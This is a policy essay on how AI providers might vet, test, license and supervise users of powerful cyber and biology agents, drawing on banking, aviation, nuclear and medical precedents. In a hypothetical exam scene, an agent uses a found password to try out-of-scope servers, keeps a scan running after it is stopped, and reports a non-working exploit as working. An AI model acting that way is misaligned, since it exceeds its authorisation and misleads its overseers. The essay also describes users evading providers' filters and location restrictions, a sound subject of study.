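Banks face a problem closer to an AI provider's, because they have many customers, take applications remotely and offer a service that most people use harmlessly. They have to verify who a customer is, find out who owns or controls a company that opens an account, understand what the account is for, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. The identity check at the start is meant to make the later monitoring useful, because a bank can only recognise an unusual transfer if it has some idea of what the customer normally does.

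In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that create companies for clients check who those clients are. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up an untraceable company, they emailed more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. International standards required the firms to identify their customers, but in almost half of the replies the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. A company they create can go on to open a bank account, so a weak check by the firm can undermine a careful one by the bank.

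TD Bank failed at the later stage, monitoring. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024, and the Justice Department said that 92% of its transaction volume had gone without automatic monitoring for about six years. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. An AI provider that vets applicants carefully but then agrees to keep no record of their requests would be in a similar position, unless it can monitor those requests another way.

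### Why most refusals fall on honest people

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a permit, 20 of them are malicious, and a check catches 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 3% of the honest ones. These numbers are illustrative, and 90% is optimistic for a check that can't observe intent. The provider stops 18 malicious applicants and admits two. It also refuses about 3,000 honest people, so only about 0.6% of those it refuses are malicious.

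The check still reduces the share of malicious people, from one in 5,000 applicants to about one in 48,500 permit holders. Whether that is worth 3,000 wrongful refusals depends on how much damage a malicious user could do and how much honest applicants lose by being refused. But more than 99% of refused applicants are not malicious, so a provider that reported them to employers or the police as suspects would almost always be wrong.

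The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of applicants who are malicious. If that share is *p*, the catch rate is *c* and the rate of wrongful refusals is *f*, the malicious share of refusals is *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Keeping the same check and changing only the base rate gives these results:

| Malicious applicants per 100,000 | Stopped | Admitted | Honest people refused | Malicious share of refusals |
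|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3,000 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 2,999 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 2,994 | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 2,940 | 38% |

About 3.2% of applicants would have to be malicious for half the refusals to be correct. If only 20 in 100,000 are malicious, catching all 20 would raise the share of correct refusals to only 0.7%. Reducing wrongful refusals from 3% to 0.1% of honest applicants would instead raise it to 15%, and about 2,900 fewer honest people would be refused.

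The real share of applicants who are malicious is hard to estimate. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but that count doesn't measure how many malicious people would volunteer for an identity check.

Some malicious people would never apply if they had to prove their identity, and this is the main thing that a simple count of refusals leaves out. Suppose that 100 malicious people would have sought access without a check, but 80 gave up when they saw that they needed a passport. If the check refused 18 of the other 20, it kept out 98 in total. If it also wrongly refused 3,000 honest people, that is about 31 for each malicious person kept out, instead of the 167 that a count of refusals suggests. None of the 80 appears in the provider's records, so the provider can't easily prove that the check deterred them.

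The check deters honest people too. If 5,000 of them decide the form isn't worth the trouble, the number of honest people shut out for each malicious one rises to about 82. The 20 malicious applicants who persist are also likely to be the best prepared, which makes the 90% catch rate doubtful. If the check catches only half of them, ten get permits.

### Scientists with genuine credentials

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It calls the people working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm, though a headline such as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* could suggest a foiled plot. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its reading of the cases.

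The first case began in May, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application read like civilian science, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, used American servers to hide its location, and later sent another company's model the questions that Claude was likely to refuse.

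In the second case, a researcher with a credible institutional background spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks those models provided mostly clerical help. In the third, Opus 5 took about an hour to help write a whole grant application on how poxviruses disable immune defences. The filters let it through because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The other two researchers were designing toxins and venom molecules, largely for medical purposes, within state-supported programmes. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports.

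All five had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use its models, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for several of the bans. Without a rule about location, ordinary vetting might well have approved most of these scientists. They were affiliated with real institutions and had technical reasons for their requests, and at least some had access to suitable laboratories. In the chikungunya case, the affiliation itself raised suspicion, but a provider that refused everyone at such institutions would mostly refuse harmless people. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

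Anthropic concludes that filters can't reliably identify intent in this kind of research, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through trusted user programmes. It wants these programmes to combine account and institutional information with retained data. The cases support retaining data more strongly than checking credentials. An affiliation can add to the concern, as it did in the chikungunya case, but the details of the research came from users' requests to Claude.

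In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a genuine employer, a legitimate purpose and authority to handle the material. The attack came before the FBI began assessing individuals for the pathogen programme, but an assessment that looks for past crimes is poorly suited to identifying a respected scientist who has not yet committed one.

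### Stolen and rented identities

Someone else can get hold of an honest applicant's permit. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an API key, a code that lets a customer's software use its AI account, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. If that account had carried a cyber permit, the thieves would have had the permit too. OpenAI requires individual members to use physical security keys, which protect a person's login but not software that runs unattended, because nobody is there to touch the key. OpenAI partly closes this gap by requiring requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from approved networks by default.

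Criminals can also buy new identities. After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts, the operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also describes unauthorised AI companies copying Claude's abilities through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. A check that catches 90% of malicious applications is much weaker against somebody who can keep applying. If each attempt is independent and has a 10% chance of success, somebody who applies seven times has a better than even chance of getting in. A provider can prevent this only if it recognises the applicant behind the new name, which is why the FBI takes fingerprints.

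An applicant with a good reputation can still intend harm. One of the extortionists claimed that two companies he had broken into and extorted had also paid him legitimate bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000. If the claim is true, he could have cited the payments in an application as evidence of honest work.

### Researchers without an employer

Requiring applicants to be affiliated with an organisation gives the provider a second party that can supervise the user, report when she leaves and pay for damage. It also excludes people who have no organisation to sign for them. The pathogen programme has no route for a scientist working alone, but this does little harm because hardly anyone can study anthrax safely without a laboratory. Security research, however, requires only a computer, and freelancers, students and volunteers find many flaws. OpenAI and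 Anthropic both reserve their more permissive cyber tiers for organisations.

The application itself is a barrier for small teams. A large company has lawyers to fill in the forms and a security department to describe, while a two-person firm may spend a week on the same application. A 2010 US presidential order on pathogens, reproduced by CustomsMobile, recorded similar concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. The order responded by putting the biological agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse in a separate class, Tier 1.

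Providers could accept other evidence from independent researchers. The maintainers of a software project could vouch for a volunteer, as a laboratory's responsible official does for a scientist. A long public record of reported and repaired flaws would be harder to fake than a company website, though the extortionist's bounties are a reason not to rely on it alone. A provider could also limit the first permit to software that the researcher runs on her own machine, which makes it much easier to establish that she is authorized to test it.

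### Raising the cost and leaving a record

Supporters of vetting can accept most of these failures and still defend it. To be worthwhile, vetting may only need to make misuse slower and more expensive, and to give investigators a name, a device and a payment to trace.

This is the best argument for identity checks, but it is weaker against organised resellers than against opportunists. The chikungunya platform's operator lost only days. The record has a similar weakness, because a stolen identity leads investigators to the victim. They may still learn, for example, which company lost its key and which other accounts used the same card.

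If checks help mainly by making misuse take more effort and by leaving a record, a provider has less reason to refuse people on weak suspicion. It could verify identity strictly, approve most honest applicants, and put more effort into watching for behaviour that doesn't match the stated purpose. In the illustrative calculation, it would catch fewer bad actors at the application stage but wrongly refuse far fewer than 3,000 people. This only works if the provider can stop an agent before it does serious damage. If a single use of a capability could cause a catastrophe, a good record would be of little help afterwards.

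### The hospital engineer's application

The provider takes a few minutes to establish the engineer's identity by matching her face to her passport and registering her security key. To confirm her affiliation, a reviewer finds the hospital network in an official register and calls the number listed there, since a forger could have put any number on the application. A background search finds nothing, which is mildly reassuring.

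The reviewer sends back the applicant's first statement of purpose, which says "security testing". In the second, she writes that she wants to find and exploit flaws in a test copy of the patient records system before a spring upgrade. The provider can compare this statement with her later use, and would easily notice if her agent started probing a bank.

Checking the engineer's authority to run the tests takes the longest. The hospital's chief information officer signs a letter listing the servers the engineer may test, but two of them belong to the company that supplies the records software. The reviewer removes those two from the list until the supplier agrees in writing. The hospital holds the permit, with the engineer as its named user, and promises to report within a day if she leaves or changes jobs.

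The provider now has good evidence that she is who she claims to be and that the hospital wants this work done, but only indirect evidence that she means well. It has no evidence that she would recognise a dangerous command before the agent ran it.

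## Testing whether the applicant is competent

Using an AI agent is more like managing than programming. The agent writes the commands, while the user decides what it may access, whether to believe its report and when to stop it. Someone can do this well without being able to write an exploit, and being an excellent programmer doesn't guarantee it.

A competent user needs at least six abilities. A written exam can test part of each, but examiners can see the rest only when the candidate works with an agent.

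| Ability | What a written question can show | What takes a practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task and its limits | She knows that "test the records system" is too vague | Her own instructions leave no gap for the agent to wander through |
| Grant the fewest permissions needed | She can pick the right access from a list | She doesn't hand over an administrator's password when the agent gets stuck |
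| Recognise failure | She can name common ways that agents go wrong | She spots one bad command among hundreds of ordinary ones |
| Check the output | She knows which claims need checking | She checks a convincing report when she is in a hurry |
| Stop the agent | She knows where the stop control is | She uses it quickly and shuts down whatever the agent left running |
| Report an incident | She knows whom to tell and how soon | She saves the logs and reports her own mistakes |

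The vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic provides little evidence of any of these abilities.

### Written exams and simulators

A written exam is cheap, and every candidate can answer the same questions. However, candidates who take it at home can ask an AI model for the answers. Having an invigilator prevents this but makes the exam slower and more expensive.

A practical exam needs a simulator, which should be easier to build for an agent than for an aircraft. The agent works in software, so an examiner can give it a copy of a network and plant traps. But the same model may take a different route each time, so two candidates never face quite the same exam. A recording of an earlier run would be identical for everyone, but it can't respond when a candidate intervenes. A sensible exam would probably use recordings to test whether candidates notice mistakes, and a live agent to test whether they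 can direct and stop it.

The exam also has to be long enough to distinguish good candidates from lucky ones. Suppose an examiner plants ten mistakes, all equally hard to find, and passes anyone who finds at least eight. A candidate who normally catches 60% of such mistakes has a 17% chance of passing, while one who catches 90% has a 7% chance of failing. With 30 mistakes and a pass mark of 24, those chances fall to about 2% and 3%. But a candidate who expects 30 mistakes, more than anyone meets in an ordinary afternoon's work, will look harder than she would at her desk.

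### The AI driver's licence

The 2024 proposal for an AI driver's licence includes no practical test. An applicant would prove her identity, take an online course and pass an online exam. The proposal estimates that all this would take five to twelve hours. The licence would be cheap, and governments might pay for it at first.

An international body such as ISO, which publishes technical standards, would set the requirements. Independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit those organisations. AI companies would have to check that each customer held a licence, and both companies and users would face penalties for breaking the rules.

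The authors chose the simplest version of almost every feature:

- One class of licence would cover every advanced AI system, because they expected any classes based on types of model to go out of date quickly.
- Applicants would face no background check. The authors thought that checks would add cost and delay and make the policy less popular, though they noted a link between American background checks for guns and a 15% drop in homicides.
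- The licence would be permanent, though they conceded that a limit might be wise if new models made the training obsolete.

One precedent is a course on research ethics from CITI, an American training provider. It takes about five hours, ends with an online exam and remains valid for five years. PhysioNet, an archive of patient data at MIT, requires researchers to take the course before it shares its records with them. A short course can reasonably teach someone how to handle a dataset, but agents are a harder subject because they can change and act on their own.

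The proposal estimates the length of the course, although no one has written a syllabus yet. It also uses the EU AI Act's "high-risk" category to define an advanced system, and that category depends largely on what a system is for. People who use a simple tool for police work might therefore need a license, while people who use a general agent that can write exploits might not.

Competition among issuers could also lower the standard. The authors expect the cheapest and most convenient licences to be the most successful, and they count quick adoption as an advantage. But applicants who only want access will choose the easiest exam, unless the international standard fixes the pass mark and somebody enforces it. Some voluntary AI certificates existed in 2024, including one for governance professionals and one from Stanford's engineering school. They may help someone earn more, but they were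 not a condition of access to any AI system.

The paper acknowledges several limitations. The licence would not address existential risks from AI or make a model behave safely in the hands of a careful user. People could avoid it by using foreign systems, and it might strengthen existing monopolies. The syllabus, the range of systems covered and the penalties all need more work.

One commenter opposed licensing altogether. He argued that any licence ultimately rests on the threat of force, and that this one would test whether people follow the arbitrary rules of committees and pressure groups instead of their expertise. He expected companies to use it against competitors, and he did not want China and Russia to have a vote on the software he could run. The point about force applies equally to driving licences, which most people accept. His worry about expertise is harder to answer, because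 questions about rules and definitions are the easiest to put in a short online exam.

### How regulators test pilots and reactor operators

Aviation and nuclear regulators repeatedly test people on the particular machine they operate. A pilot needs a type rating, an addition to the basic licence, to fly an airliner or another complex aircraft. In Britain, according to the CAA's *What to do if your rating is about to expire*, a type rating lasts 12 months, while the rating for simple single-engine aircraft lasts 24. A pilot can extend a type rating by passing a proficiency check.

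LegalFix's *§ 61.58*, a reprint of the US federal rule, requires captains of jets and of aircraft that need more than one pilot to have had a check in any such aircraft within the past 12 months, and in the type they will fly within the past 24 months. Captains must therefore prove their general skill more often than their knowledge of a specific type.

European rules may also require "differences training" when a pilot moves to a new variant of an aircraft type. This training covers only what has changed. Under EASA's *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required*, a pilot who then goes two years without flying the variant needs more training or a check, with exceptions for some light aircraft. The instructor or examiner signs the pilot's logbook.

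Nuclear operators have even less freedom to move between machines. An American operator's licence covers only the controls it names at one facility. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, describe a written exam that samples 14 subjects, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. The exam for senior operators, who direct other operators, samples up to seven more.

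Candidates must also pass an operating test, which samples 13 kinds of task during a walk through the plant and, usually, a session on a simulator. They have to recognise alarms, control the reactor in an emergency and work as part of a team. A simulator modelled on the plant must respond as the real plant would, and the plant's owner must keep testing it and correct any discrepancies. A candidate who fails must wait two months before applying again, six months after a second failure and two years after any further failure.

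Passing is only the beginning. eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets these conditions for operators of power reactors:

- The licence expires after six years, or as soon as the operator leaves the job.
- She must pass an operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle of up to 24 months.
- She must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. If she falls short, she must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before she can return.
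- Her training must keep her up to date with changes to the plant's design and procedures.

An AI provider could easily copy the minimum practice rule, because it already logs how often each permit holder uses the agent. Testing people on a particular machine is harder to copy. A plant's owner can train operators before making a planned design change, but the model behind an agent may change without warning to its users.

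### What the EU requires of staff

The EU AI Act places its duties on organisations and lets them decide how to train people. Article 4 applies to companies that provide AI systems and to organisations that use them at work. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy".

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, weakened that duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives both versions. Organisations now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the new text states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. An employer whose staff take a course and learn nothing might well satisfy the new wording, though it would have had trouble with the old. The Omnibus also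 requires the European Commission to publish practical examples and the Act's advisory board to recommend common objectives, which could eventually become something like a syllabus.

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
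- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* adds duties for the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Together, the two articles cover most of the six abilities, and Article 26 adds authority, which an exam cannot confer. A junior employee who spots a problem is little help if she needs her manager's permission to stop the agent. But neither article defines competence, requires an exam or specifies how often anyone should retrain.

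Organisations also have longer to prepare. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. In the meantime, the weakened Article 4 is the Act's main rule on staff competence.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for relying on awareness of the bias. It argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context, which also cause people to trust machines too much. Someone who has to approve 200 actions a day will probably start approving them without checking them, even if she can define automation bias.

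### Whether training helps people catch mistakes

A competence exam makes most sense if people can learn the skill it tests. Recent experiments give only indirect evidence on this.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a course in which people played the role of a language model in training. Afterwards they scored 55.22 on a scale of AI literacy, compared with 51.44 for a control group, a difference of about 7%. The improvement was uneven:

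| Part of the scale | Trained group | Control group | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data literacy | 5.51 | 4.41 | < .001 |
| Programming AI | 4.85 | 4.10 | < .001 |
| Understanding AI concepts | 5.45 | 4.82 | < .001 |
| Detecting AI | 5.16 | 4.89 | .066 |
| Recognising AI persuasion | 5.53 | 5.42 | .381 |

The *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the training had no effect. The course clearly raised scores on understanding how AI works, but the differences in detecting AI and recognising its persuasion could easily be due to chance. An examiner who used the total score would conclude that the course had worked, even if the job depended on one of the abilities that hardly changed.

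*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes earlier courses that made people more suspicious of all faces, so they identified more AI-generated ones but became worse at recognising real ones. In the paper's own experiment, intelligence analysts took a brief, expert-led course on the visual flaws that image generators leave behind. They became better at telling real images from generated ones, and their accuracy on real images also improved. This is encouraging because checking evidence is part of an analyst's job, and the images were not limited to simple portraits.

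An exam has to include plenty of sound work to distinguish skill from suspicion. Suppose a candidate reviews 40 pieces of an agent's work, half of them flawed. Before a course, she rejects ten of the flawed pieces and two of the sound ones, so she judges 28 correctly. Afterwards, she rejects 14 flawed pieces and six sound ones. She catches more mistakes but still judges only 28 correctly. If she had rejected 14 flawed pieces and only two sound ones, she would have scored 32. If the exam had contained only the 20 flawed pieces, she would have scored 14 either way.

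Telling people to check can also backfire. Aslett and colleagues (2024), cited in the same study, found that searching online to verify misinformation can make it seem more believable. Similarly, a user who asks an agent whether its own report is correct may find a false report more believable. An exam should therefore test how candidates check a result, for example whether they rerun an exploit on a clean machine.

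*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users what to expect from a model, in terms they can understand. A score of 85% on a standard benchmark means little to most people. The advice is plausible, but it does not come from a trial.

Neither experiment asked people to supervise an agent through hours of real work, so the case for a compulsory course is still weak. A provider could find out fairly easily whether the course helps by giving it to a random half of its applicants and then testing everyone on the same simulator.

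### Renewing a permit when the model changes

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median time between changes in the leading model was about seven weeks. At that pace, a five-year permit would span about 37 changes. Repeating the proposed five- to twelve-hour driver's licence course after each change would take 185 to 444 hours in total.

Most users would face fewer changes than this. A few long gaps between leading models would reduce the total without affecting the median gap, and a hospital does not switch every time a new model takes the lead. But even users who stay with one company could face frequent changes. OpenAI offered four successive cyber models between April and early November 2026, and at that rate a user would face about 25 changes in five years.

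A new model can require different habits even if the interface is the same. In OpenAI's internal test, for example, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted limits far less often than GPT-5.6-Cyber. A user of the older model would see violations often enough to stay alert. With the newer one, she might work for a year without seeing any, and then miss the first. When violations are rarer, the skill of catching them is also harder to practise and to test.

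One reply is to test lasting skills separately from knowledge of a particular model. Writing clear limits, granting few permissions and reporting incidents should change little between models, so a general certificate could cover them for several years. An endorsement, similar to a pilot's type rating, could cover a particular model's controls and typical failures. Licensing bodies could avoid unnecessary exams by following the reactor rules, which allow the NRC to waive its tests for an operator who has extensive recent experience at a comparable plant and has learned the new plant's procedures.

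Endorsements would be expensive if every model needed its own simulator exam. Very few candidates took the American exam for software engineers, and an exam for a single cyber model might be out of date before that many people had taken it. Somebody would also have to decide when a new model was different enough to need a new exam. The provider knows most about the differences, but it also wants customers to upgrade quickly.

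Short refreshers are more practical for minor changes. A half-hour lesson and test for each of 37 models would take about 18 hours over five years, or less than four hours a year. The provider could require users to pass before using the new model. At launch, though, a refresher can explain new controls better than new failures, many of which nobody has seen yet. It would need an update after each serious incident.

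People may also click through refreshers without thinking, as many do with annual office training. Airport security uses a better method to keep screeners alert. It inserts images of fake weapons among the X-rays they see. A provider could likewise plant mistakes at random in practice runs and require more training only from users who keep missing them.

### The hospital engineer's exam

The engineer takes the written exam at a test centre, without access to an AI model. She gets one important question wrong because she thinks stopping an agent also ends every program it has started.

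For the practical exam, she gets a simulated copy of the hospital's network, including the supplier's two servers, which are still outside her permission. She lists the permitted servers by address and gives the agent a temporary account with limited rights. Forty minutes later, the agent finds a password in a settings file and tries to log in to one of the supplier's servers. She notices within seconds and stops the agent, but a scan it started earlier keeps running for another six minutes.

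The agent's report lists four exploits as working. The applicant reruns each one on a clean copy and finds that one doesn't work. She then writes the supplier a short incident report with the time, the password's location and the server involved.

The examiner passes her on everything except stopping the agent. She practises for a few days and retakes only that part, much as the NRC can excuse a candidate from retaking a test they have already passed. Her new endorsement lists the model she used in the exam.

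The applicant knew during the exam that something would go wrong. After three weeks of successful runs at the hospital, she may read the log less closely. The provider therefore lets her use the agent alone only on the test copy, and asks the hospital to name someone to watch when she first works on live systems.

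## Working with an agent under supervision

A hospital that appoints someone to supervise its engineer must still decide how to supervise her. The supervisor could sit beside her until she has earned enough trust to work alone. The hospital could instead confine her work to a controlled environment, record it, and check whatever leaves. Or it could let her work freely but require another person's permission for the few acts that could do serious damage. Other fields have used all three arrangements for years.

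### Learning under a qualified person

Hospitals divide a new doctor's work into activities, such as handing over patients at the end of a shift, and decide how much supervision she needs for each. She first watches, then acts with a supervisor in the room, and later with one nearby. *Entrustable Professional Activities in final year undergraduate medical training*, which describes a German training logbook, puts this indirect supervision at level 3. At level 4 the trainee works unsupervised, with only distant oversight, and at level 5 she can supervise junior trainees.

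*Bridging the gap* describes the early steps in more detail. At first, the supervisor and the new doctor examine the patient together. Later, the doctor goes in alone, but only after the supervisor has told her what to ask and consider.

Being trusted with one activity is weak evidence that a person is ready for another. According to *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, 98% of graduating paediatric trainees reached the level for unsupervised practice in newborn care, but only 53% did in behavioural and mental health. Similarly, an engineer who can safely direct an agent to look for flaws may not be ready to have it exploit them.

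Supervisors also make many of these decisions informally. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* calls them "usually tacit" and notes that trainees get very different amounts of autonomy. Still, in *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, the students whom supervisors trusted to work alone mostly had skill ratings at or near "advanced". Trust matched the ratings most closely for activities that supervisors saw often. This is a problem for supervising agent users, because the most important skill may be stopping an agent in an emergency, which supervisors rarely see.

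American pesticide rules use a looser form of the same idea. Only certified applicators, and people working under their direct supervision, may use the pesticides that the government restricts. The uncertified worker usually needs safety training, though EPA's *Pesticides; Certification of Pesticide Applicators* (2017) also accepts a certificate for a different type of application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for direct supervision of noncertified applicators by certified applicators* (2017), the supervisor must hold a certificate for the type of work she supervises. She must also:

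- give the worker instructions for the particular site and pesticide
- make sure that the equipment is safe before each day's use
- make sure that the worker can contact her immediately
- attend in person if the product's label requires it.

According to EPA's *Who Needs to Apply for Pesticide Applicator Certification in Indian Country*, the certified applicator is "ultimately responsible" for the pesticide application and breaks federal law by using an unqualified worker. Commercial applicators must keep proof of each worker's qualifications for two years.

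The rule about labels would be easy to adapt. An AI provider could publish a list, for each model, of the tasks that need a supervisor in the room and those for which having the supervisor's phone number is enough. A phone number is less useful with agents, because an agent may finish the job before anyone answers, whereas a worker who is unsure about the wind can stop spraying and call. The user therefore has to pause the agent before asking for help, and the supervisor needs to see the same session to give useful advice.

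### Whether closer supervision prevents mistakes

The best evidence comes from medicine, and it is weaker than one might expect. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports a nine-month randomised trial at a large teaching hospital. Each of the 22 senior doctors spent part of the trial joining trainees' rounds of patients already on the ward and part staying available without joining, in random order.

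There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 without it. This difference of about 15% was not statistically significant (*p* = .21), so the trial doesn't show a benefit, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one either. The most junior doctors spoke less and felt less autonomous under closer supervision. All the senior doctors rated the quality of care highly when they joined the rounds, compared with 80% when they didn't. Since the trial didn't show that errors fell, a supervisor's impression that her presence helps is poor evidence that it does.

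The trial compared more supervision with less. Finn and colleagues explain that senior doctors in both arms directly supervised the care of newly admitted patients, and that many of the important decisions are made soon after admission.

Other studies suggest something similar, though they did not assign supervision at random. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* looked at how long trainees in three Taiwanese hospitals worked alone before a senior doctor stepped in. Patients were no more likely to return within 72 hours when trainees worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes than when they did so for less than 30, but they were more likely to return when it was longer than 120. In *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, patients recovered about equally well whether or not someone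 supervised the trainee surgeon. These results are hard to interpret because hospitals give the sickest patients to the most experienced doctors.

Supervision does not fully make up for a trainee's inexperience. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* found medication errors in only 0.1% of operations at one hospital, but the risk was markedly higher when supervised trainees gave the anaesthetic than when senior anaesthetists did.

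The medical evidence supports having a qualified person available who checks in early, but not keeping one constantly beside the trainee. It may understate the value of close supervision when trainees use agents, because there is often time to correct a mistake in a patient's care, but not after an agent deletes a database. But experts also lose control of agents, as AI companies' own tests have shown.

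### Working in a controlled environment

Secure research data centres supervise people who are already qualified. The *Secure Research Service* at Britain's Office for National Statistics lets researchers study unpublished data about people and businesses without taking the data away. It follows the Five Safes, a set of principles that several such centres share. Each principle has a rough equivalent for agents.

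| Principle | In the data centre | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Trained and accredited researchers | Vetted users who have passed a test |
| Safe projects | Ethical research with a clear public benefit | A written task that the system's owner has approved |
| Safe settings | Access only through the centre's own technology | A closed copy of the network, with no route to the internet |
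| Safe data | Records without names or other direct identifiers | Invented patients in place of real ones |
| Safe outputs | Staff check every result before it leaves | Staff check each exploit or report before anyone else receives it |

To get full accreditation, a researcher needs a degree with a significant amount of maths or statistics, or three years' experience of quantitative research. Someone who has neither can get provisional accreditation and use the centre under an accredited researcher's supervision. An independent panel considers each project, and the UK Statistics Authority publishes the names of the researchers and their projects. An AI provider could publish a similar register, but criminals could use a list of people with access to powerful exploits to choose which accounts to steal.

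The main check comes at the end, on the results. A table showing that two people in a small town have a rare disease could identify them, so the Office for National Statistics generally requires each figure to be based on at least ten people or businesses. Researchers may share draft results only with named members and sponsors of the project, and must destroy the drafts when the project ends. Those who break these rules may lose their accreditation. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, has two trained people review each output.

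Checking takes time, and during the pandemic ONS warned researchers that clearance could take up to five working days. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* describes a later change to a single level of clearance, meant to shorten the wait. HBS (2026), the Honest Broker Service for health data in Northern Ireland, tells researchers to check and lay out their own results first, because badly prepared ones take up staff time that other projects need. It rejects results that break the rules or are hard to understand. A provider could likewise return an agent's 200-page report and ask the user to submit the four findings she has confirmed.

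ONS says that the Five Safes give data owners "complete assurance", but its guide does not support this by comparing them with a less strict system. The method also suits data better than agents. A researcher who runs a bad calculation harms nobody until the result leaves the room, whereas an agent on a live network can do damage while it works. Output checks therefore protect people well when the agent works on a sealed test copy, where the main danger is that an exploit gets out. Some security firms that run a model for clients already check its findings this way.

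### Permission from a second person

Some acts are dangerous enough that even a qualified person should not decide on them alone. *What We Can Learn About Regulating AI from the Military* (Probasco and Murdick, 2023), the Time article that called for vetted and trained users, describes how the American armed forces handle such decisions. Probasco and Murdick both work at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

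Service members must qualify before they may drive a ship or fire a weapon. Depending on the task, they take courses, serve apprenticeships and pass oral exams. The requirements depend on how complicated and lethal the system is and how much the person will decide for herself. Because even qualified people get tired, bored or stressed, they also follow checklists and standard procedures.

Teams have to qualify as well as individuals. An aircraft carrier's crew and pilots must show together that they can operate safely, even though each pilot is individually qualified. A hospital could do the same by rehearsing an emergency in which the engineer stops the agent, an administrator restores the records from a backup, and the wards switch to paper. The rehearsal could reveal problems that an individual exam would not, such as an outdated phone number for the administrator.

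Authority to act is separate from both qualifications. An officer with authority to release weapons must still ask the ship's captain before launching certain types. The captain may know less about the missile than the officer, but more about whether firing it would escalate a conflict or use up a scarce weapon. Time suggests requiring specific authorisation, as well as qualifications, for especially consequential uses of AI.

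The article gives no figures on how much harm this prevents, and the military's record includes serious failures. In August 2007, US Air Force staff mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several people had skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads. Adding another approver does little good if that person assumes someone else has already done the check.

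### What the supervisor sees and can stop

With an agent, the three arrangements would give the supervisor different information and different powers.

| | Learning under a qualified person | Controlled environment | Second person's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | Someone qualified on the same model | Trained checkers outside the project | Someone responsible for the system at risk |
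| What they see | The user's instructions and the agent's actions, live | The session record and every file that would leave | The proposed action, its target and its likely effects |
| When they may intervene | At any time | Before anything leaves, or on an alert | Before the action runs |
| What the log keeps | Instructions, actions and the supervisor's corrections | All activity and each decision to release a file | The request, the decision, the reason and both names |

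A hospital might train a new user under a qualified person, keep most of her work in a test copy, and require permission for the few actions that touch live systems. The supervisor also needs the power to stop the agent without first persuading the user, who may be more senior or in a hurry.

### One person with 50 agents

Supervision gets much harder when each user runs many agents. Suppose one person runs 50 agents, and each takes 20 consequential actions an hour, such as changing a live setting or logging in to another machine. Together they take 1,000 actions an hour. If each action takes one minute to review, checking them all would require about 17 reviewers working without a pause. A single reviewer could check 60 an hour, or 6%.

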